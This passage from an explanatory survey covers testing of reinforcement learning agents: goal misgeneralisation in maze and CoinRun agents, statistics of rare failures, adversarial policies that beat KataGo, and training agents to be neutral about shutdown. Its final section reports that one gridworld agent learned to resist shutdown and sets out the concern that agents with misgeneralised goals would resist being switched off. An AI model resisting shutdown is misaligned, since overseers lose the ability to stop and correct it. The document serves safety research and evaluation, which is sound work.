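The two kinds of evidence agree well here, since each edit mainly increased the failures it was meant to increase. Enemies can change direction, which may account for the smaller rise in the other enemy column. In the last row, truly invisible buzzsaws caused far more failures than the edit did, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them that the internal analysis missed. This is the corridor problem again, where the agent can still use one cue after the other is removed. The researchers edited out hazards but not the coin, so these results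 don't settle how much the coin guided the agent's actions.

The method also worked best on the networks that generalised best. Two researchers rated how interpretable the features were in networks trained on different numbers of levels. With 1,000 training levels, they judged between 10% and 21% of the features interpretable, and with 100,000 levels between 70% and 96%. The networks trained on 100,000 levels also completed over 99% of unseen levels, compared with about 74% for those trained on 1,000. Hilton and colleagues call these ratings illustrative, since the judgements were subjective and the raters could partly guess which network they were looking at. Still, the ratings suggest that overfitted networks, which people would most like to understand, are harder to interpret.

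### Cheese or corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) gives the most thorough comparison of an agent's behaviour and internal workings. It studies one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. This agent sometimes heads for the wrong place. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 region in the upper right corner.

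The researchers first studied the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes with the cheese elsewhere. In each maze, they found the "decision square", where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. The agent got the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so it was not simply seeking the corner. They then fitted a statistical model to predict when the agent would get the cheese, using the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, and both the straight-line and path distances from the decision square to the cheese. The model's predictions were right 82.4% of the time. Straight-line distance from the decision square still mattered after accounting for the number of steps, which suggests that the agent is drawn to cheese that is close in a straight line, even if the path to it is long.

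This analysis compared different mazes without varying each feature separately, so it shows only which features correlate with the agent's choice. Its accuracy of 82.4% is 11 percentage points higher than always predicting "cheese" would achieve. Mini and colleagues take the result as evidence that the agent has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

The researchers examined a layer of the network with 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid out roughly like the maze. In 11 of the channels, the high values appeared where the cheese was. To test whether the network used these channels to locate the cheese, the researchers replaced their values with values recorded in another maze. When the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, the agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same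 place, which served as the control, the move changed in only 11%. Because the control figure isn't zero, the channels must also carry other information.

The researchers could steer the agent by raising just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, which often sent it towards the matching part of the maze. They measured how well steering worked with a score based on the average probability of the moves along the direct path to a target square. In 13-by-13 mazes with no cheese, changing one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and changing all 11 gave 0.695. Putting cheese on the target square worked better than either, so the network must have had other ways of finding cheese that the researchers had not located.

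The agent sometimes ignored the artificial signal, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese, particularly when the target was far from its usual route to the corner. When an agent walks past real cheese, its behaviour alone doesn't show whether it failed to detect the cheese or detected it and went elsewhere. But the researchers had put the artificial signal into the network themselves, so a missing signal can't explain the cases where the agent ignored it.

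Other edits showed that the account of the agent's internal workings was incomplete. Mini and colleagues recorded the layer's activity in a maze with and without cheese and took the difference. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar edit for the corner made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to. If each edit had simply turned a desire up or down, both directions should have worked. The edits were useful for changing behaviour, but the researchers had to run the agent to find out which ones worked.

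The behavioural pattern mostly held across more than a dozen networks trained with different cheese regions, but the detailed study of network internals focused mainly on one. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* applies the same approach to an agent that must collect three coloured keys in order before it can reach a gem. That agent's network has five convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, compared with 15 in the maze network. The follow-up calls replication in other environments and network designs the most critical next step.

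## Rare failures and differences between training runs

A behavioural test samples both episodes and agents. The tester picks some of the episodes the agent could play, where an episode is a single play of a level from start to finish. The agent is also a sample, because the same training method with another random seed would have produced a different network. Mini and colleagues ran their main maze network in about 5,000 mazes, which is a large sample of episodes but a sample of one agent. Running it in more mazes would give a better estimate of how often that network goes for the cheese, but they had to look at other networks to learn how often the training method produces networks like it.

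### A thousand episodes without a failure

Suppose an agent plays $n$ test episodes and never fails. If it fails each episode independently with probability $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. At the usual 95% confidence level, a tester rules out any $p$ that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest $p$ that survives satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.$$

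For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives $p\approx 3/n$.

After 1,000 episodes without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. The test can't distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails three times in every thousand episodes. Making the bound ten times tighter takes ten times as many episodes without a failure.

A failure rate of 0.3% would be excellent in a maze game and terrible in a car. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a company that judges a single at-fault crash to outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is then worth deploying only if it crashes less than once in 100 million miles. By the $3/n$ bound, the company would need 300 million miles without a crash to be 95% confident of that. (An appendix to their paper puts the chance of seeing no failures in $2/p$ episodes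 at over 50%. The formula printed beside it gives about 14%, so random testing is slightly less hopeless than the appendix suggests.)

### When the bound does not hold

The derivation multiplies the same probability $n$ times, which is correct only if the episodes are independent. Suppose a tester runs the agent 20 times on each of 50 levels, and neither the game nor the agent has any randomness. Every repeat of a level is identical, so the tester has 50 results, not 1,000, and the bound is 6%. Near-copies cause a milder version of this problem. For the 1,000 maze designs stored in four rotations each, the safe choice for $n$ is the number of distinct designs in the test.

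The bound also doesn't hold if designers reuse the test levels. If they correct the agent after each failure and rerun the same levels until it passes, the last run is guaranteed to have no failures, so they need to use new levels for it.

The bound also applies only to the distribution that supplied the test levels. An agent could have a failure rate of 0.3% because it fails on every level of one rare kind that makes up 0.3% of the test distribution. If that kind makes up 30% of the levels the agent meets later, it will fail on 30% of them. More generally, if no kind of level becomes more than $r$ times as common as it was in the test, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of $r$. When the new distribution contains levels that the test could never have produced, there is no such $r$, and the test gives no bound. Even if an agent succeeded on a million CoinRun levels with the coin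 at the right-hand end, that would therefore put no limit on how often it misses a coin placed somewhere else.

### Learning where an agent fails

Even with independent episodes and a fixed distribution, random testing can be too slow to be useful. Uesato and colleagues showed this with two kinds of simulated agent. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body and earned reward for standing up. It started each episode in a different standing pose and failed if the humanoid's head dropped below 0.7 metres.

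Across five trained humanoids, the median failure rate was about one fall in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall. Training had taken fewer than 300,000, so someone who tested a humanoid for as many episodes as it was trained on could easily conclude that it never falls.

The researchers' alternative was to learn which starting conditions are dangerous. Let $f_*(x)$ be the probability that the agent fails from starting condition $x$. A tester who knew $f_*$ could simply keep running the agent from the worst $x$. Nobody knows it, and learning it from the finished agent would take many failures, which the finished agent hardly ever supplies. Earlier versions of the agent fail much more often, however, and their failures come free with the training records. The method uses them as follows:

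1. For each training episode, record the starting condition, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the training procedure was adding to the agent's actions, and whether the agent failed. Discard the earliest episodes, in which it failed very often.
2. Train a separate network on these records to predict failure. Its output, $f(x)$, is an approximation of $f_*(x)$.
3. Draw 10,000 random starting poses (1,000 tracks for the car) and compute $f$ for each. This is cheap because it involves no simulation.
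4. Run the finished agent from the pose with the highest predicted risk. If it doesn't fall, draw new poses and repeat.

Uesato and colleagues compared this method with random testing and with a simple alternative that reused the starting conditions from which the agent had failed in training. The table gives the median expected number of episodes until the first failure across five agents, with the range in brackets.

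| Agent | Random testing | Repeating old failures | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1,000 (200–2,700) | No better than random | 5 (3–11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) | 33 (19–56) |

The median time to find a fall was 77 hours of simulation with random testing and 6 minutes with the predictor, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Retesting poses that had led to earlier falls also helped with most of the humanoids. It found no falls for one of them, because the agent had learned to cope with those poses while still falling from others.

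### From finding failures to estimating their rate

Because the predictor picked the poses, a fall every 33 episodes isn't the humanoid's failure rate in ordinary use. Importance weighting corrects for this by giving less weight to failures from starting conditions that the test made more common than usual. Suppose one pose in a thousand is awkward in ordinary use, and the agent falls from half of the awkward poses and from no others, so its true failure rate is 0.05%. If a tester starts half of 1,000 episodes from awkward poses, the agent will fall about 250 times. Awkward poses are 500 times as common in this test as in ordinary use, so each fall counts as 1/500. The weighted total is about half a fall in 1,000 episodes, which matches the true rate of 0.05%.

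In general, let $P(x)$ be the probability of starting condition $x$ in ordinary use and $Q(x)$ its probability in the test, and let $c_t$ be 1 if episode $t$ ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_t)}{Q(x_t)}\,c_t.$$

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions of the test, as long as $Q$ includes every condition from which the agent can fail. Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate varies least when $Q(x)$ is proportional to $P(x)\sqrt{f_*(x)}$, and they use their predictor $f$ in place of $f_*$.

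They then counted how many episodes each method needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability. For the car, the weighted method needed 750 episodes and random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, the weighted method needed 15,000 and random testing needed 510,000. These savings are much smaller than those for finding one failure, because an estimate of the total rate has to cover every kind of failure, including those that are harder to trigger.

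An unbiased estimate can still be misleading in a single test. If the predictor rates a dangerous pose as low-risk, the test will seldom include it. Most repetitions of the test would then underestimate the failure rate and a few would hugely overestimate it, although the average would still be correct. Uesato and colleagues expect this to be uncommon because a predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate the risk. For the humanoid, they also designed the predictor to give higher risks to poses unlike those in its training data. They also suggest running random tests alongside the weighted ones and using the random estimate if the random tests find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

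They also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid, saved at different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, even with more episodes than training had used, so it gave no basis for choosing among those 36. With the weighted method, they chose a version more than three times as reliable. The last version was not a safe default, because reliability rose and fell during training.

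The method depends on earlier versions of the agent failing in ways related to the final agent's failures, an assumption Uesato and colleagues state. It is plausible for a body that loses its balance, since a pose that topples a weak agent is probably also hard for a strong one. It is less plausible for failures that appear only once the agent becomes skilled. The early versions of the tree-chopping agent in Shah and colleagues' collection were too clumsy to cut down every tree, so a predictor trained on their records would have had no examples of that failure. The method also draws all its starting conditions from the training distribution, so it would find a rare moved coin faster than random testing only if the generator sometimes moved the coin.

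### Opponents that look for mistakes

In a two-player game, the opponent is part of the situation and can look for the agent's worst mistakes. Go is a demanding case because the best programs are far stronger than any human. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the leading open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits" per move, and more visits generally mean stronger play.

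Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights, and during games it could only make legal moves.

The researchers' first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points under the computer rules in use. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games that followed.

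The researchers repeated the attack against the repaired program and got a different adversary. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. This "cyclic" attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which the researchers estimate KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

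The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. The researcher won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

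KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts had played against it, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier use of these weaknesses. Its average results were excellent because they came from games against ordinary opponents, who don't try to build that kind of ring. Its training also lacked such opponents, because in self-play KataGo met only an opponent with its own habits and weaknesses. An idealised version of self-play provably ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training had evidently not reached that point. More games against ordinary opponents would have tightened the bound on how often KataGo loses to them, but would have given no bound for an opponent that sets out to exploit it.

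KataGo appears to lose these games because it lacks a skill, not because it learned the wrong goal. For most of a typical lost game, its network estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. It seems to be playing to win but badly misjudging whether the ring is safe. A network's choice of moves can be inconsistent with its value estimate, as it was in CoinRun, but nothing suggests that KataGo was pursuing some other outcome.

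### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped working, and it lost all 50 games against a network from May 2023, with KataGo using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended networks. Using a slightly different cyclic attack, it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

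In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks and tried two more. In one, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In the other, they changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which scans the board for local patterns. Its developer had suggested that it might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, one that fails for large groups. The researchers therefore trained a new program from scratch with a vision transformer, which doesn't have the same bias towards local patterns.

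| Program | Successful attack | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, practice on cyclic positions | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such practice | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such practice | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, practice on newer attacks too | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
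| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer program | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones to set up a recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. This is odd because KataGo had trained under that rule, and its input marks the moves the rule forbids.

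The win rates in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because the amount of search and the effort put into each attack differ. The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. After nine rounds, KataGo also lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attacks it had trained against. Tseng and colleagues conclude that it is easy to stop a fixed attack but hard to stop the next one. People see the cyclic attacks as much alike and about equally easy to avoid, whereas KataGo seems to have learned the particular versions it practised on.

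An agent may also withstand an adversary only because that adversary is weak. During the nine rounds, three intermediate versions of KataGo seemed fairly robust because the adversaries trained against them had poor win rates, but the final adversary beat all three. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training.

They suspect self-play is the common cause, now that a different type of network has shown the same weakness. They also think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, but in their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Searches that need less computing would help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one, MADRID, which looks for situations that expose an agent's weaknesses. It doesn't require training an adversary and isn't tied to one type of agent.

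KataGo's developers announced strong new networks on their site, KataGo Distributed Training, in March and April 2026. The latest network with published attack results appears to be from May 2024, so it is unclear how the 2026 networks would perform against a newly trained adversary.

An exhibition match in July 2026 gives some idea of KataGo's strength in ordinary play. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that Shin, the top-ranked human player, took a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points, because he thought people can't beat the program in an even game. He lost the first game and won the next two. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he won the last one with calm, territorial play, and said afterwards that he still couldn't claim to beat KataGo consistently on those terms. Three games are too few to say more, but Shin wanted two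 extra stones for a normal game, while an expert using the cyclic attack had been able to beat an earlier version after giving it nine.

### The same training, a different preference

Separately trained Go programs shared a weakness. In other cases, agents trained in exactly the same way behave differently, so testing any one of them would give the wrong idea of the rest. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) studied these differences in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* by training over 1,000 agents and testing them for more than 10 million episodes.

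In Maze II, an agent trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line. A follow-up study found that the agent often couldn't see the line, which made its apparent preference for the gem weaker evidence than it had seemed. The game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line disappear about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time.

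Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version with 5-by-5 mazes, no dead ends, and objects in pure colours that stayed visible. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train 100 agents for each set-up, changing only the random seed, which determined both the network's starting weights and the training levels. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels.

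Skill and preference were measured separately for each agent. Skill was measured by the average length of an episode, which was about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. Preference was measured by how often the agent reached one object before the other. An agent heading for a visible line happened to step on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so 80% was counted as a full preference.

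Most of the 100 agents trained on the yellow line remained skilful and strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, but a few had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line and many others preferred the gem. A tester with only one of these agents might have reported, with good evidence from 1,000 episodes, that such agents follow shape or that they follow colour, depending on the agent.

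The explanation seems to lie in how a computer stores colour. The agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can find a yellow line using the red grid, the green grid or both, and earn the same reward. These choices have different effects in the tests. The table shows what an agent using only one grid would detect on a black background.

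| Objects in the test | Using only the red grid | Using only the green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Red line and yellow gem | Both | Only the gem |
| Green line and yellow gem | Only the gem | Both |
| Red line and green line | Only the red line | Only the green line |

So an agent that goes for the yellow gem and ignores a red line may just be using the green grid, where the red line doesn't appear, rather than distinguishing gems from lines.

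The evidence supports this account but doesn't fully confirm it. The original game's background textures are unevenly coloured, which could explain why red and green lines gave different results. When the researchers made all backgrounds black and trained 100 new agents, the two colours gave much more similar results. Given a red line and a green line, these agents split roughly evenly. Those that preferred green to red also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the table predicts, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a closer relationship. They also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red grid shows the line. About half of these agents went for a yellow line and half for a red gem. The researchers had expected them to be consistent and say they can't explain the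 split.

### One agent in 512

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found the most unusual agents in a larger batch of 512, trained to reach a white line. The white line appears in all three grids, so agents can find it in more ways. Each agent was tested on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair. Only one agent, number 439, was highly skilled and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another, number 2875, did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

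The researchers found these agents by searching a large table of results for anything strange, and such a search will always turn up something. One agent seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan, but these preferences were all so close to even that the researchers dismissed the pattern as almost certainly chance. Agent 439's preference was strong and measured over 1,000 levels, so noise can't plausibly explain it. The frequency of such agents is much less certain, because with one case in 512, a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 90.

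Taking 1 in 512 at face value, the chance of meeting at least one such agent in $k$ training runs is

$$1-\left(\frac{511}{512}\right)^{k}.$$

The chance is about 2% with 10 runs and 18% with 100. Raising it to 95% would take roughly 1,530 runs. Few researchers could train that many agents, even small ones, and many reinforcement learning papers use ten runs or fewer.

The bound for clean episodes also applies to clean training runs. If ten agents from ten seeds all behave well, a tester can be 95% confident that no more than about 26% of the agents produced by the method behave badly. (The $3/n$ shortcut gives 30%, because it is accurate only for small probabilities.) The bound is still about 26% even if each of the ten agents passed a million episodes.

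### Why more episodes cannot replace more runs

The colour experiment shows that the underspecification D'Amour and colleagues found in image, medical and language models can also affect an agent's goals. An agent earns full reward on every yellow line whichever grid it uses, so longer training gives it no incentive to switch, as in the corridor. Training levels that paired the yellow line with a plain red or green decoy would provide that incentive.

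A short calculation shows how the two samples combine. Suppose a tester measures the average preference of agents trained by some method, using $k$ agents and $n$ independent episodes for each. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance between agents and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between episodes of a single agent. The standard error of the average, its typical distance from the true value, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{kn}}.$$

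Adding episodes per agent shrinks only the second term. If half of all agents choose the green line 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time, then $\sigma_b=0.3$ and $\sigma_w^2=0.16$. Ten agents with 1,000 episodes each give a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points. Giving each agent 100,000 episodes leaves it at about 9.5. Dividing the original 10,000 episodes equally among 100 agents reduces it to about 3.

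The average also describes this method poorly, since no agent has the average preference of 50%. For scores from a handful of runs, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends giving intervals instead of single figures and plotting the whole distribution. It also favours the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results before averaging. This gives a stable comparison of two algorithms' typical performance, but it has a drawback for safety because it discards the runs that went wrong. A tester looking for agents like number 439 should publish the results of every run.

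### Claims about an agent and claims about a method

The number of training runs a tester needs depends on the claim. To show that a method *can* produce an agent with the wrong goal, one agent is enough, such as the CoinRun agent that ran past a moved coin. To show that a particular agent is reliable on a stated range of levels, the tester needs many independent episodes of that agent, but no agents trained from other seeds. Someone about to deploy one trained network mostly needs this second kind of evidence. That evidence no longer applies once the developers retrain the network, and Uesato and colleagues' results with 50 humanoids show that it may not apply even to a version saved slightly later in the same run.

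A claim about a training method, such as "training with varied coin positions teaches agents to seek coins", needs evidence from many runs. An agent's use of the red or green grid is a fact about one training run, but some findings hold across runs. Langosco and colleagues saw agents trained with other seeds run past the coin too. The cyclic weakness in Go is more general still, because attacks have worked against several programs that different teams trained separately, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt. Wang and colleagues' adversary, trained only against KataGo, beat Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5% without further training, and people using the attack won much more often. A weakness that appears in so many separate programs must come from something they share.

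Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that nobody can afford to train the largest AI models hundreds of times with different seeds. They advise care with explanations of such a model's behaviour, since an explanation could be correct for the model researchers examined and wrong for another trained the same way.

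## Agents trained to be neutral about shutdown, and how they were tested

Most of the experiments so far looked for goals that the designers had not intended. Designers can also specify a pattern of choices that a tester can observe, train an agent to show it, and check whether the agent still shows it in situations it hasn't met. The philosopher Elliott Thornley and several co-workers have done this for shutdown. They worry that an agent with the wrong goal might resist shutdown, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off.

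Leike and colleagues had already tested shutdown in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small grid games that scored agents on a performance measure hidden from them, so an agent could earn full reward and still score poorly. According to *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024), an agent trained in the shutdown grid with the Rainbow algorithm allowed shutdown, while one trained with A2C learned to resist it. The Rainbow result fitted an earlier theory that some algorithms never reward an agent for avoiding shutdown. Thornley and colleagues object that this guarantee is too weak, because the agent might still misgeneralise and resist shutdown after training.

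### No preference about when to stop

Thornley and colleagues want an agent that pursues its task well but doesn't prefer a longer or a shorter run before shutdown. They define preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X when offered both, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Their agent should have preferences between runs of the same length, such as more coins over fewer, but none between runs of different lengths.

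This differs from ordinary indifference. Suppose an agent prefers a long run with four coins to a long run with three. If it considered a short run with two coins exactly as good as each of them, it would also have to consider the two long runs equally good, but it prefers the one with four coins. The agent's preferences are therefore incomplete, meaning that no single score can rank all the runs.

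Thornley and colleagues reject the alternative of training an agent to prefer early shutdown, because a capable agent might then sacrifice other goals to hasten its own shutdown, for example by behaving badly on purpose.

Random choice also sounds risky, since an agent that tosses a coin in training might toss one when deciding whether to resist shutdown. Thornley and colleagues reply that the two decisions are different. In training, the agent picks a run length outright. In the wider world it can only change the odds of an early or late shutdown, and changing them usually costs something. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a continuation of the same work, state the result they rely on. Let $X$ be a short run and $Y$ a long one, with $X^-$ and $Y^-$ as worse versions of each. For any probabilities $p$ and $q$ strictly between 0 and 1, the agent prefers

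$$pX+(1-p)Y\quad\text{to}\quad qX^-+(1-q)Y^-.$$

A neutral agent won't accept a worse result at every run length to make one length more likely. The proof relies heavily on a further condition, "If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts", which the researchers consider a plausible requirement for competent agency. Whether a trained agent satisfies this condition therefore matters as much as whether it chooses lengths at random.

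### One grid worked through

The agents move up, down, left or right in a grid with walls, coins and a button that delays shutdown. In an example from the 2026 study, the agent is shut down after two steps, or after three if it presses the button by moving onto it. It can reach a coin worth 2 without pressing the button, or press the button and reach a coin worth 4.

Neutrality is the entropy of the run lengths, which measures how evenly the agent's choices are spread over them:

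$$\text{neutrality}(\pi)=-\sum_{l}\Pr_\pi(L=l)\log_2\Pr_\pi(L=l).$$

With two possible lengths, it is 0 if policy $\pi$ always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length of its run:

$$\text{usefulness}(\pi)=\sum_{l}\Pr_\pi(L=l)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi(C\mid L=l)}{\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}(C\mid L=l)},$$

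where $C$ is the value of the coins collected. The table applies both measures to five possible policies in the example grid, ignoring the small discount for later coins.

| Policy | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average coin value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always press, then take the 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Never press, take the 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Press 90% of the time, take the best coin either way | 0.47 | 1 | 3.8 |
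| Press half the time, take the best coin either way | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Press half the time, but miss the 4 after pressing | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The designers want the fourth policy, even though it collects less than the first. They deliberately defined usefulness so that this difference does not affect it, because scoring agents on total coins would favour those that always delay shutdown.

### A reward that falls with repetition

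To train for both properties, the researchers have the agent play the same grid many times in a row, and they make a run length pay less the more often the agent has already chosen it. On play $i$, a coin of value $c$ earns

$$\lambda^{N_i(l)-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m},$$

where $N_i(l)$ is the number of earlier plays on which the agent chose the current length $l$, $k$ is the number of lengths available, $m$ is the most the agent could collect at that length, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The name for this is Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST.

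The 2026 study used $\lambda=0.9$ and 32 plays for its grid agents. In the example grid, an agent that always presses the button and takes the coin worth 4 earns 1 on the first play but about 0.2 on the last, for a total of 15.9. An agent that presses the button with probability one half and takes the best coin either way earns about 32.7 on average. Strict alternation would earn slightly more, but the agent can't alternate because nothing it observes distinguishes one play from another. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy with the highest expected reward is both maximally neutral and maximally useful.

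The incentive weakens as the agent approaches an even split. An agent that pressed 79% of the time would still earn about 28, so imperfectly trained agents could easily end up somewhat favouring one option.

### Testing on new grids

The agents in the 2024 study were tabular. They stored a separate entry for each observation, so they could not apply what they had learned to a new layout. Cullen and colleagues replaced the tables with neural networks and used separate sets of grids, with 976 for training, 96 for validation (choosing the settings) and 200 for testing. They split the designs into these sets before rotating and reflecting them, which prevents the leakage between rotated mazes described earlier, and they used the test set only once, for the final scores.

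The researchers trained agents with two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO, for 100 million steps each. The "default" agents in the table earned an ordinary reward for coins. Each score is an average over five random seeds.

| Agent | Usefulness, training | Usefulness, test | Neutrality, training | Neutrality, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, default | 0.947 | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.886 | 0.742 | 0.845 | 0.747 |
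| A2C, default | 0.911 | 0.635 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.839 | 0.769 |

The DReST agents were clearly more neutral than the default agents. They mixed run lengths in grids they had never seen, while the default agents settled on one length in each grid. The DReST agents' average score of 0.747 is harder to interpret, because different patterns of behaviour could produce it. An agent would get this score by splitting its choices 79 to 21 in every grid. It would get almost the same score by splitting them evenly in three quarters of the grids and always choosing the same length in the rest, which would mean it had a preference about shutdown in a quarter of the test. Cullen and colleagues write that their agents chose at random in each environment, which points to a moderate imbalance throughout, but the average alone can't confirm this.

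The DReST agents were also more useful on the test grids, by 11% for PPO and about 17% for A2C (the paper reports 18%, slightly more than its rounded scores give). This surprised the researchers, who suggest that random choices during training helped prevent overfitting.

The difference in usefulness could have other explanations. Usefulness depends on the run lengths an agent chooses. If short runs are easier, an agent that mixes short and long runs would score higher than an equally skilled agent that always delays shutdown. Comparing the agents separately at each length would test this. The researchers also tuned the agents unevenly, trying 48 combinations of settings for PPO with the DReST reward and only 18 for PPO with the default reward.

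### How many grids did the test contain?

The 200 test grids are probably 25 designs in eight versions each, since a grid without symmetry has eight versions under rotation and reflection. The researchers expanded the training set's 34 basic designs into 272 grids in this way, then added shifted copies of the smaller designs to reach 976. If some of the test grids are shifted copies too, the test set would contain fewer than 25 designs.

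Eight versions of one design still provide more information than one version, because an ordinary network doesn't automatically treat a rotated grid like the original. How much more depends on the correlation $\rho$ between an agent's scores on two versions of the same design. The 200 grids are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{200}{1+7\rho}$$

independent ones. This is 200 if the scores are unrelated, 44 if the correlation is 0.5, and 25 if the agent always does equally well on every version. In the last case, even a test without a single failure would only rule out failure rates above about 11%, by the earlier bound for clean records.

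The spread that Cullen and colleagues report doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of test grids. The usefulness of the PPO agents trained with DReST had a standard deviation of only 0.004 across seeds, but all five agents were tested on the same 200 grids. A different set of 25 designs might have changed the average by much more. The choice of designs matters less for the comparison with default agents, which were tested on the same grids.

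A side experiment measured how much training on the copies helped. After 20 million steps, PPO agents trained with DReST on only the 34 designs scored 0.51 for usefulness and 0.52 for neutrality on the test. Adding rotations and reflections raised these scores to 0.63 and 0.70, and adding shifted copies raised them to 0.74 and 0.81.

### Paying to change the shutdown time

The grids test whether agents choose run lengths at random, but the safety argument requires that agents refuse to give anything up to change the odds of shutdown. The latest version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, from July 2026, tests this with two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

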